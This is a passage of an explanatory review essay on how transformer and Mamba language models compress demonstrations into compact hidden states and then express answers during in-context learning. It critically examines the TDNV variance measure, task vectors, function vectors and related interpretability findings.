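# Compression and expression in in-context learning: a two-phase account of transformer hidden states

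## In-context learning and the claim of two phases

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers call each worked example a demonstration and write K for the number of demonstrations in a prompt. The query follows the demonstrations and is an input whose output the model has to supply. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query.

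*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates in-context learning with two letter tasks. After the demonstrations a → b and b → c, the query c should give d, the next letter of the alphabet. After a → A and b → B, the same query should give C. The weights and the query are the same in both cases, so the demonstrations alone account for the different answers.

The model need not form a separate representation of a task such as "next letter" or "uppercase". As Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) point out in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, the output could be an arbitrary function of the demonstrations and query together. A nearest-neighbour method, for instance, would compare the query with each demonstration's input and work from the closest match, without ever summarising the task. Under the two-phase account, early layers build such a summary and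 later layers use it.

### Hidden states and the query position

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to thousands of numbers, and then passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Current models have between 12 and more than 100 layers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

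A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step for the last token of a prompt as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a feed-forward network (a small neural network that treats each position on its own), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$th attention head.

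Attention heads move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. At a given position, the head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, multiplies the hidden states there by a learned matrix, and adds the results in proportion to the weights. Because later positions contribute nothing, the query cannot affect the hidden states of the demonstrations, but the query tokens and any that follow can draw on every demonstration at every layer. After the last layer, another learned matrix converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

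In the letter prompts, the final token is the arrow after the query. The model predicts the answer from this position, called the query position, and most studies of in-context learning examine the hidden state there. If the two prompts contain the same number of demonstrations, the vector at the final arrow is identical in both before the first layer, but after the last layer it has to yield d in one and C in the other. All of the difference enters through attention to earlier tokens, one layer at a time. A researcher who records the hidden state after each layer can therefore look for the depth at which the task becomes detectable and follow what happens to it afterwards.

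### Compression, then expression

Jiang and colleagues propose that the layers of models capable of in-context learning work in two phases. In the early layers, the compression phase, the hidden state at the query position comes to represent what the demonstrations have in common. This state is most compact at some layer in the middle. In the later layers, the expression phase, the model combines the compact state with the query to produce the answer. For example, it combines "next letter" with the query c to produce d.

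"Compact" here means that the choice of demonstrations has less effect on the hidden state in the middle of the model, although the vector has as many entries there as at either end. For example, a hundred prompts for the next-letter task might use different demonstrations, such as f → g and p → q in one and a → b and t → u in another. If the hidden state reflects the rule and little else, the hundred vectors lie close together and far from the vectors that a hundred uppercase prompts produce. Jiang and colleagues measure this with task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), which divides the spread within tasks by the distance between them, so a low value means that tasks are both compact and distinct.

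The reason the spread grows again afterwards is less obvious. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, where the spread within a class keeps shrinking with depth, relative to the distance between classes. A classifier only has to output the class, so every picture of a cat can end up with the same hidden state. In in-context learning, the model has to answer a particular query rather than name the task. Two next-letter prompts with the queries c and m need the answers d and n, so their hidden states must become different before the last layer if the model is to get both right.

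The division resembles the design of the original transformer, which had an encoder to process the input and a decoder to generate the output. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained modern encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. Their largest encoder-decoder model had 14 encoder layers and 14 decoder layers, with a separate attention mechanism to carry information from the encoder to the decoder. Its decoder-only counterpart had a single stack of 32 layers and one kind of attention. Decoder-only models now dominate, and their design has no boundary between processing the examples and producing an answer.

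They also have no built-in bottleneck, a narrow point through which all information must pass. The hidden state has the same width in every layer, and the late layers at the query position can still attend to the demonstrations directly. If early layers do compress the task, this behaviour comes from training and is not required by the design, which is why Jiang and colleagues find the resemblance to encoder-decoder models notable. The resemblance is loose in one respect. An encoder, as Barolo notes, produces a vector for every input token, so the decoder can draw on all of them, whereas the two-phase account concerns one vector at one position.

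Jiachen Jiang, Yuxin Dong, Jinxin Zhou and Zhihui Zhu, of Ohio State University, submitted the first version of their paper on 22 May 2025 and called the second phase "expansion". By October 2025 they had retitled the paper *From Compression to Expression*, and they presented it under that title at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the first version's abstract, later layers "expand" the compact representations to incorporate the query and generate the prediction. The revised abstract uses "express" instead of "expand" but is otherwise nearly the same.

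"Expression" fits the claim better than the earlier term, "expansion", which describes only the geometry of a cloud of points growing wider. The cloud can widen because the model is producing different answers or because information about the task is being lost in noise. The first version already claimed more than widening, since according to its summary the later layers "apply these compact representations to the query to generate the output". "Expansion" was also easy to confuse with a term from research on the intrinsic dimension of hidden states, meaning the number of directions needed to describe them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes that research as distinguishing regimes of "expansion, contraction, and abstraction", with expansion listed first. However, calling a rise in variance "expression" presupposes its cause.

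### Task vectors and function vectors

The idea that a model condenses its demonstrations into one vector is older than the variance measure. In October 2023 Hendel and colleagues proposed to split in-context learning into two functions. One, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector without regard to the query. The other, $f$, applies that vector to the query $x$ with no further access to the demonstrations:

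$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T$ is the whole model. They copied the hidden state at the arrow from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without them, and called it a task vector, a term borrowed from work on directions among a model's weights. Over 18 simple tasks, the models with this vector kept roughly 80 to 90 per cent of their ordinary in-context accuracy, while without it they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. Copying worked best at a layer in the middle of the model.

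In the same month, Todd and colleagues looked for the components that carry such information to the query position. They found a small set of attention heads, ten in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and summed the heads' average outputs into what they called a function vector. Adding this vector to zero-shot prompts raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, then described the process in encoder-decoder terms, half a year before the two-phase paper. They start from a formula that treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden task $z$:

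$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, z)\; p(z \mid \mathcal{D})\, dz$$

The factor $p(z \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability of each possible task $z$ given the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, and $p(y_* \mid x_*, z)$ is the probability of an answer $y_*$ given the query $x_*$ and the task. Inferring the task and then applying it are two steps, but the formula doesn't specify which layers perform them, so a model could satisfy it while mixing both steps in every layer. Jiang and colleagues also claim that the steps occur in different layers, and they propose looking for the boundary by comparing several tasks at every depth.

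### Three claims to test separately

The account combines a descriptive, a functional and a universal claim, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The descriptive claim is that TDNV falls and then rises across the layers of a trained model. A curve that fell all the way to the last layer, as in image classifiers, would count against it, and so would a flat curve or one with several dips of similar depth. Jiang and colleagues found flat curves in models with random weights, and the two-part pattern disappeared when every demonstration paired its input with an unrelated output. Both findings support the claim because they make it unlikely that the formula or the architecture alone produces the U shape.

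The functional claim is that the compact state encodes the task and the model uses it to reach the answer. A variance curve cannot establish this, because hidden states may cluster by task without affecting the output. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a test of whether a state encodes the task. It counts a task vector as successfully formed if inserting it gives accuracy close to ordinary in-context learning and better than zero-shot. If a state from the most compressed layer failed this test, that would be evidence against the account.

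Passing the insertion test shows that the compact state is sufficient, but not that the model relies on it. In an ordinary prompt, the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. If an experimenter disrupted the compact state in a full prompt and accuracy held up, the model would have another route from the demonstrations to the answer. That would cast doubt on the functional claim, even if the curve and the insertion test had both come out as predicted.

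Researchers also disagree about how a compact state arises. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, argue that the hidden state of a zero-shot query contains information for all possible tasks, and that in-context learning works by removing what the intended task does not need. In their account the demonstrations act as a filter, whereas Jiang and colleagues describe early layers that extract the task from the demonstrations. Either process would bring hidden states closer together, so a falling curve is consistent with both accounts.

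The claim that the pattern is universal is the most open to refutation. Jiang and colleagues call it "universal" across model architectures on the project page for *From Compression to Expansion*, and their paper reports it for ten tasks on letters and short lists and for five families of models, including Mamba, which doesn't use attention. If the claim extends to in-context learning in general, a model that does any task well from demonstrations should show the same pattern. One model that succeeded without it would refute the strict claim, though the pattern could still be typical.

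Han and colleagues found a possible exception among tasks. They trained a transformer on a mixture of regression problems from four families, and it learned three of them well although their hidden states overlapped heavily in the middle layers. Han and colleagues propose that one core algorithm solves all three, so the model doesn't need to tell them apart. Consistent with this, the three families also shared attention heads. The model was small and the problems were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how common such cases are in large language models. It does show that a model can perform well without distinct task states, and that much depends on what one counts as two tasks.

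The universal claim also extends to measures, so a second reasonable measure that moved differently over the same layers would count against it. Three papers offer candidates. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, also find two stages, but in different quantities. In their classification tasks, hidden states of queries with different correct labels become separable in early layers, and later layers align them with the directions that the output layer uses to tell the labels apart. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality* reports that entropy, an index of how many directions the token representations occupy, falls into the middle layers and rises again, yet the representations near the low point perform poorly on tests of meaning. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language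 Models* (2026) reports that, on a reverse-dictionary task, the number of directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance instead rises sharply in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 70B. That is compatible with a low TDNV, which depends on how far hidden states spread relative to the distance between tasks, not on how many directions they spread in. But it rules out treating "compression" as a single property that every measure of the middle layers should detect.

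## Measuring compression with variance across prompts

A single hidden state has no spread, so a test for compactness needs many prompts. Jiang and colleagues choose several tasks and sample N prompts for each. All prompts contain the same number of demonstrations, but the demonstrations differ. They run the model on each prompt as usual, record the hidden state at the query position after every layer, and calculate compactness from these vectors.

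### From hidden states to a ratio

Let $h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state for prompt $i$ of task $t$ after layer $\ell$. Averaging over the prompts gives the task mean, and the within-task variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$\bar{h}_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}, \qquad \mathrm{var}_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| h_{i,t}^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_t^{(\ell)} \right\|_2^2$$

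The between-task distance is the squared distance between two task means. For each pair of tasks, TDNV divides the average of the two variances by this distance. The full formula adds up these pair ratios over all T tasks:

$$\text{TDNV}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{var}_{t'}^{(\ell)}}{2\left\| \bar{h}_t^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_{t'}^{(\ell)} \right\|_2^2}$$

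The division removes the effect of scale. If a layer doubled every vector, the variance and the squared distance would both quadruple, and their ratio would not change. Without the division, hidden states that grow with depth could appear to become less compact. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) looked for the closest pairs of last-token states among a large set of prompts. In GPT-2 Small, even these minimum distances grew with depth.

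Consider two tasks with equal variance, measured at three depths:

| Layer | Variance of each task | Squared distance between means | Pair ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Late | 9 | 12 | 0.75 |

From the early to the middle layer, the variance falls to a quarter and the squared distance grows fivefold, so the ratio falls by a factor of 20. From the middle to the late layer, the ratio rises because the variance grows ninefold. The tasks also move further apart, which alone would have lowered the ratio from 0.1 to about 0.08.

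The same three ratios, 2, 0.1 and 0.75, would also arise if the variance stayed at 4 and the squared distance went from 2 to 40 and then to 5.3. Nothing would have contracted, and the late rise would come from the tasks moving closer together. The abstract of *From Compression to Expression* describes the early layers as producing "compact and discriminative representations". TDNV merges these two properties into one number, so a curve of the ratio alone cannot show which of them changed.

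*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) handles this better because it reports the numerator and denominator of its ratio separately, so a reader can tell whether the categories contracted or moved apart. The ratio is close to an inverted TDNV. It compares two categories of task at each layer by dividing the squared distance between the category means by the sum of the variances.

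### Neural collapse as the source of the measure

The ratio comes from research on image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained networks of three designs on seven image datasets, and kept training them after they made almost no errors on the training images. During this late stage, the vectors in the last layer before the classifier moved closer to the mean for their class. The class means moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as such an arrangement allows, and the classifier's weight vectors lined up with them. By the end, the network's prediction was in effect the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this combination neural collapse.

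Papyan and colleagues described the spread with covariance matrices. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, replaced these with a simpler quantity, the class-distance normalized variance of two classes:

$$V_f(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_1) + \mathrm{Var}_f(Q_2)}{2\left\| \mu_f(Q_1) - \mu_f(Q_2) \right\|^2}$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into a vector, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the distributions of images in the two classes, and $\mu_f$ and $\mathrm{Var}_f$ are the mean and variance of the resulting vectors. Replacing classes with tasks in this formula gives the pair ratio in TDNV. In this version, collapse means that the ratio, averaged over pairs of classes, tends to zero as training continues. The original definition required only that the variance vanish. Galanti et al. (2022) point out in *Generalization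 Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* that this makes the variance small relative to the distance between class means only if those means are also properly scaled and far apart.

When Jiang and colleagues adopted the ratio, they changed both the labels and what the ratio is compared across. Papyan and colleagues tracked it in one layer during training, whereas a TDNV curve compares it across the successive layers of a model at one point in time.

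Hendel and colleagues made a simpler version of the comparison in 2023. They extracted 50 task vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and a different query each time. Vectors from the same task lay closer together than vectors from different tasks. TDNV turns this kind of comparison into a number that researchers can track across layers.

### Sums, averages and small samples

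In the first version of the paper, one of the two groups of tasks has five letter tasks: copying a letter, capitalizing it, and giving the letter one place before, one place after or two places after it. These make 20 ordered pairs, and the formula adds up their ratios without dividing by 20. Taken literally, a TDNV of 1 would therefore mean that the ratio of variance to squared distance between tasks averages 0.05.

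Jiang and colleagues interpret a TDNV above 1 as the point at which "the within-task variance exceeds the between-task distance", and they report that accuracy drops sharply beyond it. That interpretation is correct for an average over pairs, but the formula they print is a sum. The curves probably show averages. If they showed sums, a TDNV of 1 would mean an average ratio of 0.05. The tasks would then still be far apart, so their overlap could hardly explain a sharp loss of accuracy. Averaging is also the usual practice. Galanti and colleagues average over pairs of classes, as do Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), who use the same ratio in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*.

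The choice multiplies the value at every layer by the same constant, so it does not affect the shape of a curve or which layer is most compressed. It does affect thresholds and comparisons between sets of tasks. Ten tasks make 90 ordered pairs and five make 20, so a sum over ten tasks would be 4.5 times as high as a sum over five even if every pair were equally well separated.

Because TDNV averages ratios that have the distance between two tasks in the denominator, one pair of similar tasks can outweigh all the others. Suppose that, of the ten pairs formed by five tasks, nine had a ratio of 0.1 and one had a ratio of 10. The average would be 1.09, above the supposed threshold, even though nine pairs were clearly separate. TDNV therefore depends partly on which tasks the experimenter chooses, and a table of the individual pair ratios would be a useful check.

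The curve is least reliable at its early end. Before the first layer, the vectors at the final arrow are identical, so the variance and the distance are both zero and the ratio is undefined. In the next few layers, the task means may still be close together, in which case much of the measured distance comes from chance differences between the sampled prompts. On average, the squared distance between two sample means exceeds the true value by the sum of the two variances divided by N. With N = 100 prompts per task, two tasks that didn't differ at all would have a measured pair ratio of about 50, although the true ratio would be infinite. Galanti and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between the sample ratio and the population ratio, and its error terms also grow as the means get closer. A high starting value therefore shows that the tasks are not yet distinct, but its exact height means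 little.

### One query or many

Prompts for one task can differ in their demonstrations, in their query, or in both. A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two contributions:

$$\mathrm{var}_t = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid q]\big)$$

The first term is the spread of hidden states among prompts that share a query $q$ and differ only in their demonstrations, averaged over queries. The second is the spread among the mean states for different queries.

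If the queries vary, variance should rise in the late layers because different queries need different answers. In the table above, the late variance of 9 might consist of 1 from the demonstrations and 8 from the queries. The state would then depend on the choice of demonstrations no more than it did in the middle layer, and "expression" would be a fair name for the late change. But a model would need this spread among queries to answer correctly whether or not it first formed a compact summary of the task. When queries vary, the late rise is therefore weak evidence for the two-phase account, and the evidence comes mostly from the earlier decline.

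With a fixed query, by contrast, the task determines the answer, as the class does in image classification. If every next-letter prompt ends in the query c, for example, every correct answer is d. By analogy with neural collapse, the spread should then keep shrinking to the last layer. If it rose instead, the explanation would have to be something other than the late layers spreading the states out to give different answers. These layers might bring in details of particular demonstrations, which they can still reach through attention, or the model might favour d strongly after some sets of demonstrations and only slightly after others.

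The first version of the paper describes its prompts in both ways. It says that a plot of the most compressed layer shows two tasks that share the same query, and that without demonstrations both tasks give the same vectors. A little later it says that the mean for each task averages over different queries as well as different demonstrations. These statements could both be true if every task used the same list of queries, or if different experiments had different designs.

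Hendel and colleagues' results suggest that the query plays a small role at the depth where task vectors work best, because their vectors stayed clustered by task even though the query changed each time. The results don't show what happens in later layers, where the ambiguity matters. Running several sets of demonstrations with each query and plotting the two terms of the identity separately could resolve it.

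### The direction of the spread

TDNV adds up variance over every direction in the space of hidden states, but most directions may have no bearing on which task a state belongs to. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, use a version of the ratio that counts only the variance along the line joining two class means:

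$$\tilde{V}_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}^{\top}\, \Sigma_i\, u_{ij}}{d_{ij}^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$, $u_{ij}$ is the unit vector from one mean to the other, and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of class $i$, which gives its variance in every direction. Luthra and colleagues studied networks trained on unlabelled data and found that the directional ratio became small during training even where the ordinary ratio stayed large.

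The late layer of the worked example shows how much the direction of the variance can matter, even when the pair ratio stays at 0.75. Suppose the variance of 9 is spread evenly over 300 directions, one of which is the line between the two task means. The variance along that line is then 0.03, so the standard deviation is 0.17. The halfway point is 1.73 from either mean, so a state would have to be more than ten standard deviations from its own mean along the line to be closer to the wrong one. If all of the variance lies along the line instead, the standard deviation is 3, and about 28 per cent of the states are closer to the wrong mean, assuming they follow a bell curve.

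Luthra and colleagues review earlier results that put an upper bound on the error of a nearest-mean classifier, and this bound decreases as the average ratio decreases. A high ratio doesn't guarantee high error, so the late rise in TDNV is compatible with a model in which the task can still be clearly identified from every hidden state. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* includes a similar warning that its own ratio doesn't necessarily rank layers by how well a linear boundary could separate the categories. Yang and colleagues measure this separability directly, along with alignment to the output layer.

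A few very large entries can also dominate the result if they vary across prompts. Because differences are squared, an entry that varies a hundred times as widely as the others gets ten thousand times their weight. An entry that changes with some incidental feature of the prompt could therefore outweigh the rest, whereas a large entry that stays constant across prompts has no effect, because it cancels out of both the variance and the distance. The risk is real in language models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) links the compression of representations in the middle layers to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a small number of entries. A researcher could test whether such entries drive a TDNV curve by recomputing it without them, or after rescaling every direction to equal variance.

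Means and variances also describe a cloud of points poorly unless it is roughly round. If the states for one task formed two tight clusters at opposite corners of a square, and the states for a second task formed two more at the other corners, both tasks would have the same mean. Each task's variance would be large even though its clusters were compact. The pair ratio would therefore be enormous, but a later layer could easily tell the tasks apart because it can compute nonlinear functions.

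### Compact states and lost information

"Compression" suggests that the model discards information. Information theory has its own account of this, the information bottleneck, which holds that a good representation of an input keeps what is useful for predicting a target and drops the rest. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, give the standard objective. For an input X and a target Y, the representation Z should minimize

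$$I(Z; X) - \beta\, I(Z; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets how much information about the target is worth. For in-context learning X would be the prompt. The natural choice for Y is less obvious, because the early layers might keep what identifies the task while the late layers need what identifies the answer.

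A fall in TDNV does not show that a model has discarded anything in this sense. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never lead a decoder-only transformer to the same last-token state. They treat the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. For the smooth components they assume, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states, and they show that ordinary training does not move a model into the small set where the distance is zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

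A hundred next-letter prompts that form a tight cluster therefore still have a hundred different states, and each state in principle identifies the demonstrations in its prompt. This does not show that the later layers can use such small differences. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly, but it requires the hidden states at every position. They left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

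Mutual information is awkward to apply to such a model. In a network without randomness whose states vary continuously, $I(Z; X)$ can be infinite. Researchers often get round this by adding a little random noise to the states, which blurs differences smaller than the noise. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Sakamoto and Sato prove that

$$I(Z; X \mid Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\left\| \tilde{g}(X) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{g}(X) \mid Y] \right\|_2^2$$

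The left side is the superfluous information, which is the information Z contains about the input that doesn't help predict the target. On the right, $\tilde{g}(X)$ is the representation before the noise, divided by the maximum length of any representation, so the expectation is a within-class variance. If this variance is small enough, the superfluous information must also be small.

Sakamoto and Sato proved this for classifiers. If Y stands for the task, the bound offers some support for describing a fall in within-task variance as compression. It doesn't support describing a fall in TDNV as a whole that way, because it contains no distance between tasks. In the second version of the worked example, the variance stayed at 4 and only the distance changed. TDNV fell by a factor of 20, but the bound would not have tightened, provided that the longest vector stayed the same length.

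The converse does not hold either, because a representation can contain little information without being compact. Adilova and colleagues show this with a toy model in which they can adjust the spread of the states around their class means and the amount of added noise. Mutual information is low when the clusters are tight, but also when they are loose and the noise is strong. Only the tight clusters give a low variance ratio.

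They then trained around 500 classifiers, mostly on images and some on news text, and compared the ratio with estimates of mutual information in the finished models. On the training data, Adilova and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.75 in one family of models and −0.46 in the other, so tighter clusters tended to go with more information about the input, the opposite of what is usually expected. The direction also varied across three training set-ups that they singled out, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. They suspect that a third factor, perhaps how well a model generalizes, influences both quantities.

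The correlations come from comparing different classifiers with built-in noise, not the layers of one model. Estimates of mutual information in high dimensions also depend heavily on the method. We therefore can't use the correlations to predict what an information measure would show across the layers of a language model during in-context learning. They are still good evidence that measuring one kind of compression is no substitute for measuring the other, and TDNV measures only the geometric kind.

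### Other positions in the prompt

TDNV at the query position also doesn't measure what happens at other tokens. A model could work out the task at the tokens of the last demonstration and move the result to the final arrow several layers later. TDNV at the arrow would then fall when the result arrived, and the "compression phase" would partly reflect the timing of that move. Similarly, if TDNV at the arrow rose in late layers, a compact summary could still exist at an earlier token, where attention could reach it. The first version of the two-phase paper partly fills this gap by computing TDNV at the arrow inside each demonstration, but not at the inputs and outputs on either side of those arrows, where a summary could also form.

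## The variance curve in trained language models

Jiang and colleagues measured TDNV in five families of language models. Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder are transformers, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token without attention. Most of the detailed results come from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a code-writing model with about seven billion weights. They made it their default because it learned symbolic tasks better from demonstrations. They sampled 100 prompts for each of ten tasks, with 15 demonstrations per prompt by default.

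| Letter task | Answer to c | List task | Answer to [a, b, c] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the letter | c | First item | a |
| Next letter | d | Last item | c |
| Uppercase | C | Length | 3 |
| Previous letter | b | First item in uppercase | A |
| Two letters on | e | Last item in uppercase | C |

As described, the letter-task prompts all end in the same query and differ only in their demonstrations, which answers part of the question about queries. The remark about averaging over different queries comes from a later experiment on mean task vectors.

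With a single query, each task in a group has a different answer, as the table shows. Hidden states that cluster by task therefore also cluster by answer, and TDNV cannot distinguish the two. Early-exit accuracy is still low in the compression phase, so the output classifier cannot yet decode the answer there, but the model might already encode it in another form. Prompts with different tasks but the same answer could help separate the effects of task and answer. For example, copying c and finding the letter after b both give c, so if the middle layers represent the task, the hidden states for these two kinds of prompt should form separate clusters.

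### The shape of the curve

In all five model families, TDNV fell over the early layers and rose over the later ones. Jiang and colleagues plot the curves but do not tabulate the layer or value of each model's minimum. For the default model, they treat layers 15 and 16 as "intermediate" when they analyse attention, which would put the minimum about halfway through a model of roughly 30 layers. They also state that this model's minimum TDNV stays below 1 as long as fewer than 40 per cent of the demonstrations are wrong. Near the minimum, task-vector accuracy starts to fall and early-exit accuracy starts to rise.

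The two-phase account predicts the early decline. The late rise is harder to interpret because, with a single query, every next-letter prompt has the same correct answer.

Mistakes could account for some of the rise. Suppose the model answers 20 of the 100 next-letter prompts with the same wrong letter, and in the late layers the states for the wrong letter lie at a distance D from the states for the right one. Even if the states within each group are identical, the split produces a within-task variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × D² = 0.16 D². The task means might also move closer together, since the five answers are all single letters. Plotting the within-task variance and the distance between task means separately would show whether they do.

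A related measurement gives a different picture of the late layers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) groups hidden states by both the task and the last token, and divides the variance within groups by the total variance. For two equally common tasks with equal variances, this fraction is a simple function of the pair ratio r:

$$\frac{SS_{\text{within}}}{SS_{\text{total}}} = \frac{r}{r + 1/4}$$

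The pair ratios of 2, 0.1 and 0.75 from the worked example become fractions of 0.89, 0.29 and 0.75, so a U-shaped curve in one measure would also be U-shaped in the other. But in three experiments the fraction was small at every layer by the end of the context, and over the context as a whole it was smaller in later layers. One would expect this from the analogy with neural collapse when the task and the last token together determine the answer.

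The two results do not strictly contradict each other. The total variance in the second study includes differences between last tokens, so late layers that push different tokens apart would lower the fraction even if nothing contracted. The models and tasks also differ. But the comparison suggests that a late rise is not inevitable in a transformer that infers tasks from context, which increases the need to explain the rise with a fixed query.

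### Letters and lists together

DeepSeek-Coder-7B also showed a U-shaped curve on the list tasks and on all ten tasks together. Task-vector accuracy and early-exit accuracy followed patterns similar to those for the letter tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is universal across tasks.

The mixed set is weaker evidence of generality than it may seem, because it contains no new tasks. Of its 90 ordered pairs, 20 compare two letter tasks, 20 compare two list tasks, and 50 compare a letter task with a list task. In those 50 pairs, one prompt ends in a letter and the other in a bracketed list. A model can tell the tasks apart by this difference alone, so the hidden states would differ even without demonstrations. Only the other 40 pairs test whether the model has inferred a rule, and the two separate experiments had already covered them.

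### A model without attention

A Mamba layer reads the prompt from left to right and updates a fixed-size memory at each token. At the final arrow, that memory must hold everything the layer has kept from the 15 demonstrations. Mamba therefore does have a bottleneck, but across tokens rather than across layers. The memory is the same size in every layer, so its size alone cannot explain why TDNV falls in the early layers and rises in the later ones.

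Mamba's U-shaped curve shows that the pattern does not require attention. Most research on task vectors and function vectors offers explanations based on attention heads, which can at best describe how transformers produce the curve. Perhaps training any network to predict the next token favors pooling the examples before answering. Different mechanisms could also produce similar curves, in which case the similarity would be weak evidence that Mamba and transformers share a process.

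An earlier paper, *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024), reported that Mamba matched transformers on simple mathematical functions and on more complex language tasks. After probing the intermediate layers, it concluded that the two kinds of model optimise their predictions in similar ways.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found less uniform results when they intervened on six models with between one and 1.5 billion weights. Following Todd and colleagues, they added the average outputs of the most influential attention heads to zero-shot prompts. Mamba has no attention heads, so they treated each of its layers as one head. On fact-recall tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the intervention improved the transformers and Mamba, with a large effect from Mamba's middle layers. It had little effect on Mamba2, Mamba's successor,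 although Mamba2 also learned these tasks from demonstrations. In two hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space layers, nearly all of the improvement came from attention.

The result for the original Mamba fits the two-phase account well. Measuring TDNV in Mamba2 would be more informative, because Wang and colleagues suspect that Mamba2 learns in context without function vectors. A U-shaped curve would mean that the pattern does not depend on function vectors, and a flat one would mean that Mamba2 learns in context without the supposedly universal pattern.

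### Model size

Jiang and colleagues studied the effect of size using the Pythia family, whose models share a design and training data. Between 14 million and 410 million weights, larger models had a lower TDNV in the middle layers. They also answered more queries correctly, both with ordinary demonstrations and with a task vector inserted from each model's best layer. Jiang and colleagues infer that larger models extract the task from the demonstrations more effectively, and that this explains their better performance.

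The correlation fits that explanation but does not establish it. Larger Pythia models have wider hidden states, usually have more layers, and handle text better in general, and any of these differences could both improve accuracy and lower TDNV. Comparing tasks within one model would be more informative because model size would be constant. If compactness matters for performance, the model should do best on the tasks whose hidden states are most compact relative to their distance from other tasks.

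The comparison also covers only the smaller models in the family, which goes up to 12 billion weights. The largest model compared is about a seventeenth the size of DeepSeek-Coder-7B. It remains unknown whether the minimum continues to fall in larger models or levels off once a model has mastered the tasks.

Jiang and colleagues restrict their universal claim to models "exhibiting ICL capabilities" (ICL stands for in-context learning), so a weak or flat curve in one of the smallest models is no counterexample if the model can hardly do the tasks. But testing the claim requires a standard of success that does not depend on the curve. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a flat curve as a sign that the model was not learning in context.

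### Saliency maps

TDNV at the final arrow shows how hidden states from many prompts are arranged, and leaves open which earlier tokens the information came from. Jiang and colleagues investigate this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each attention connection matters for the correct answer. In layer $\ell$, the connection through which position $i$ draws on position $j$ gets the score

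$$s_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \Bigl| \sum_{h} a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}\, g_{ij}^{(\ell,h)} \Bigr|$$

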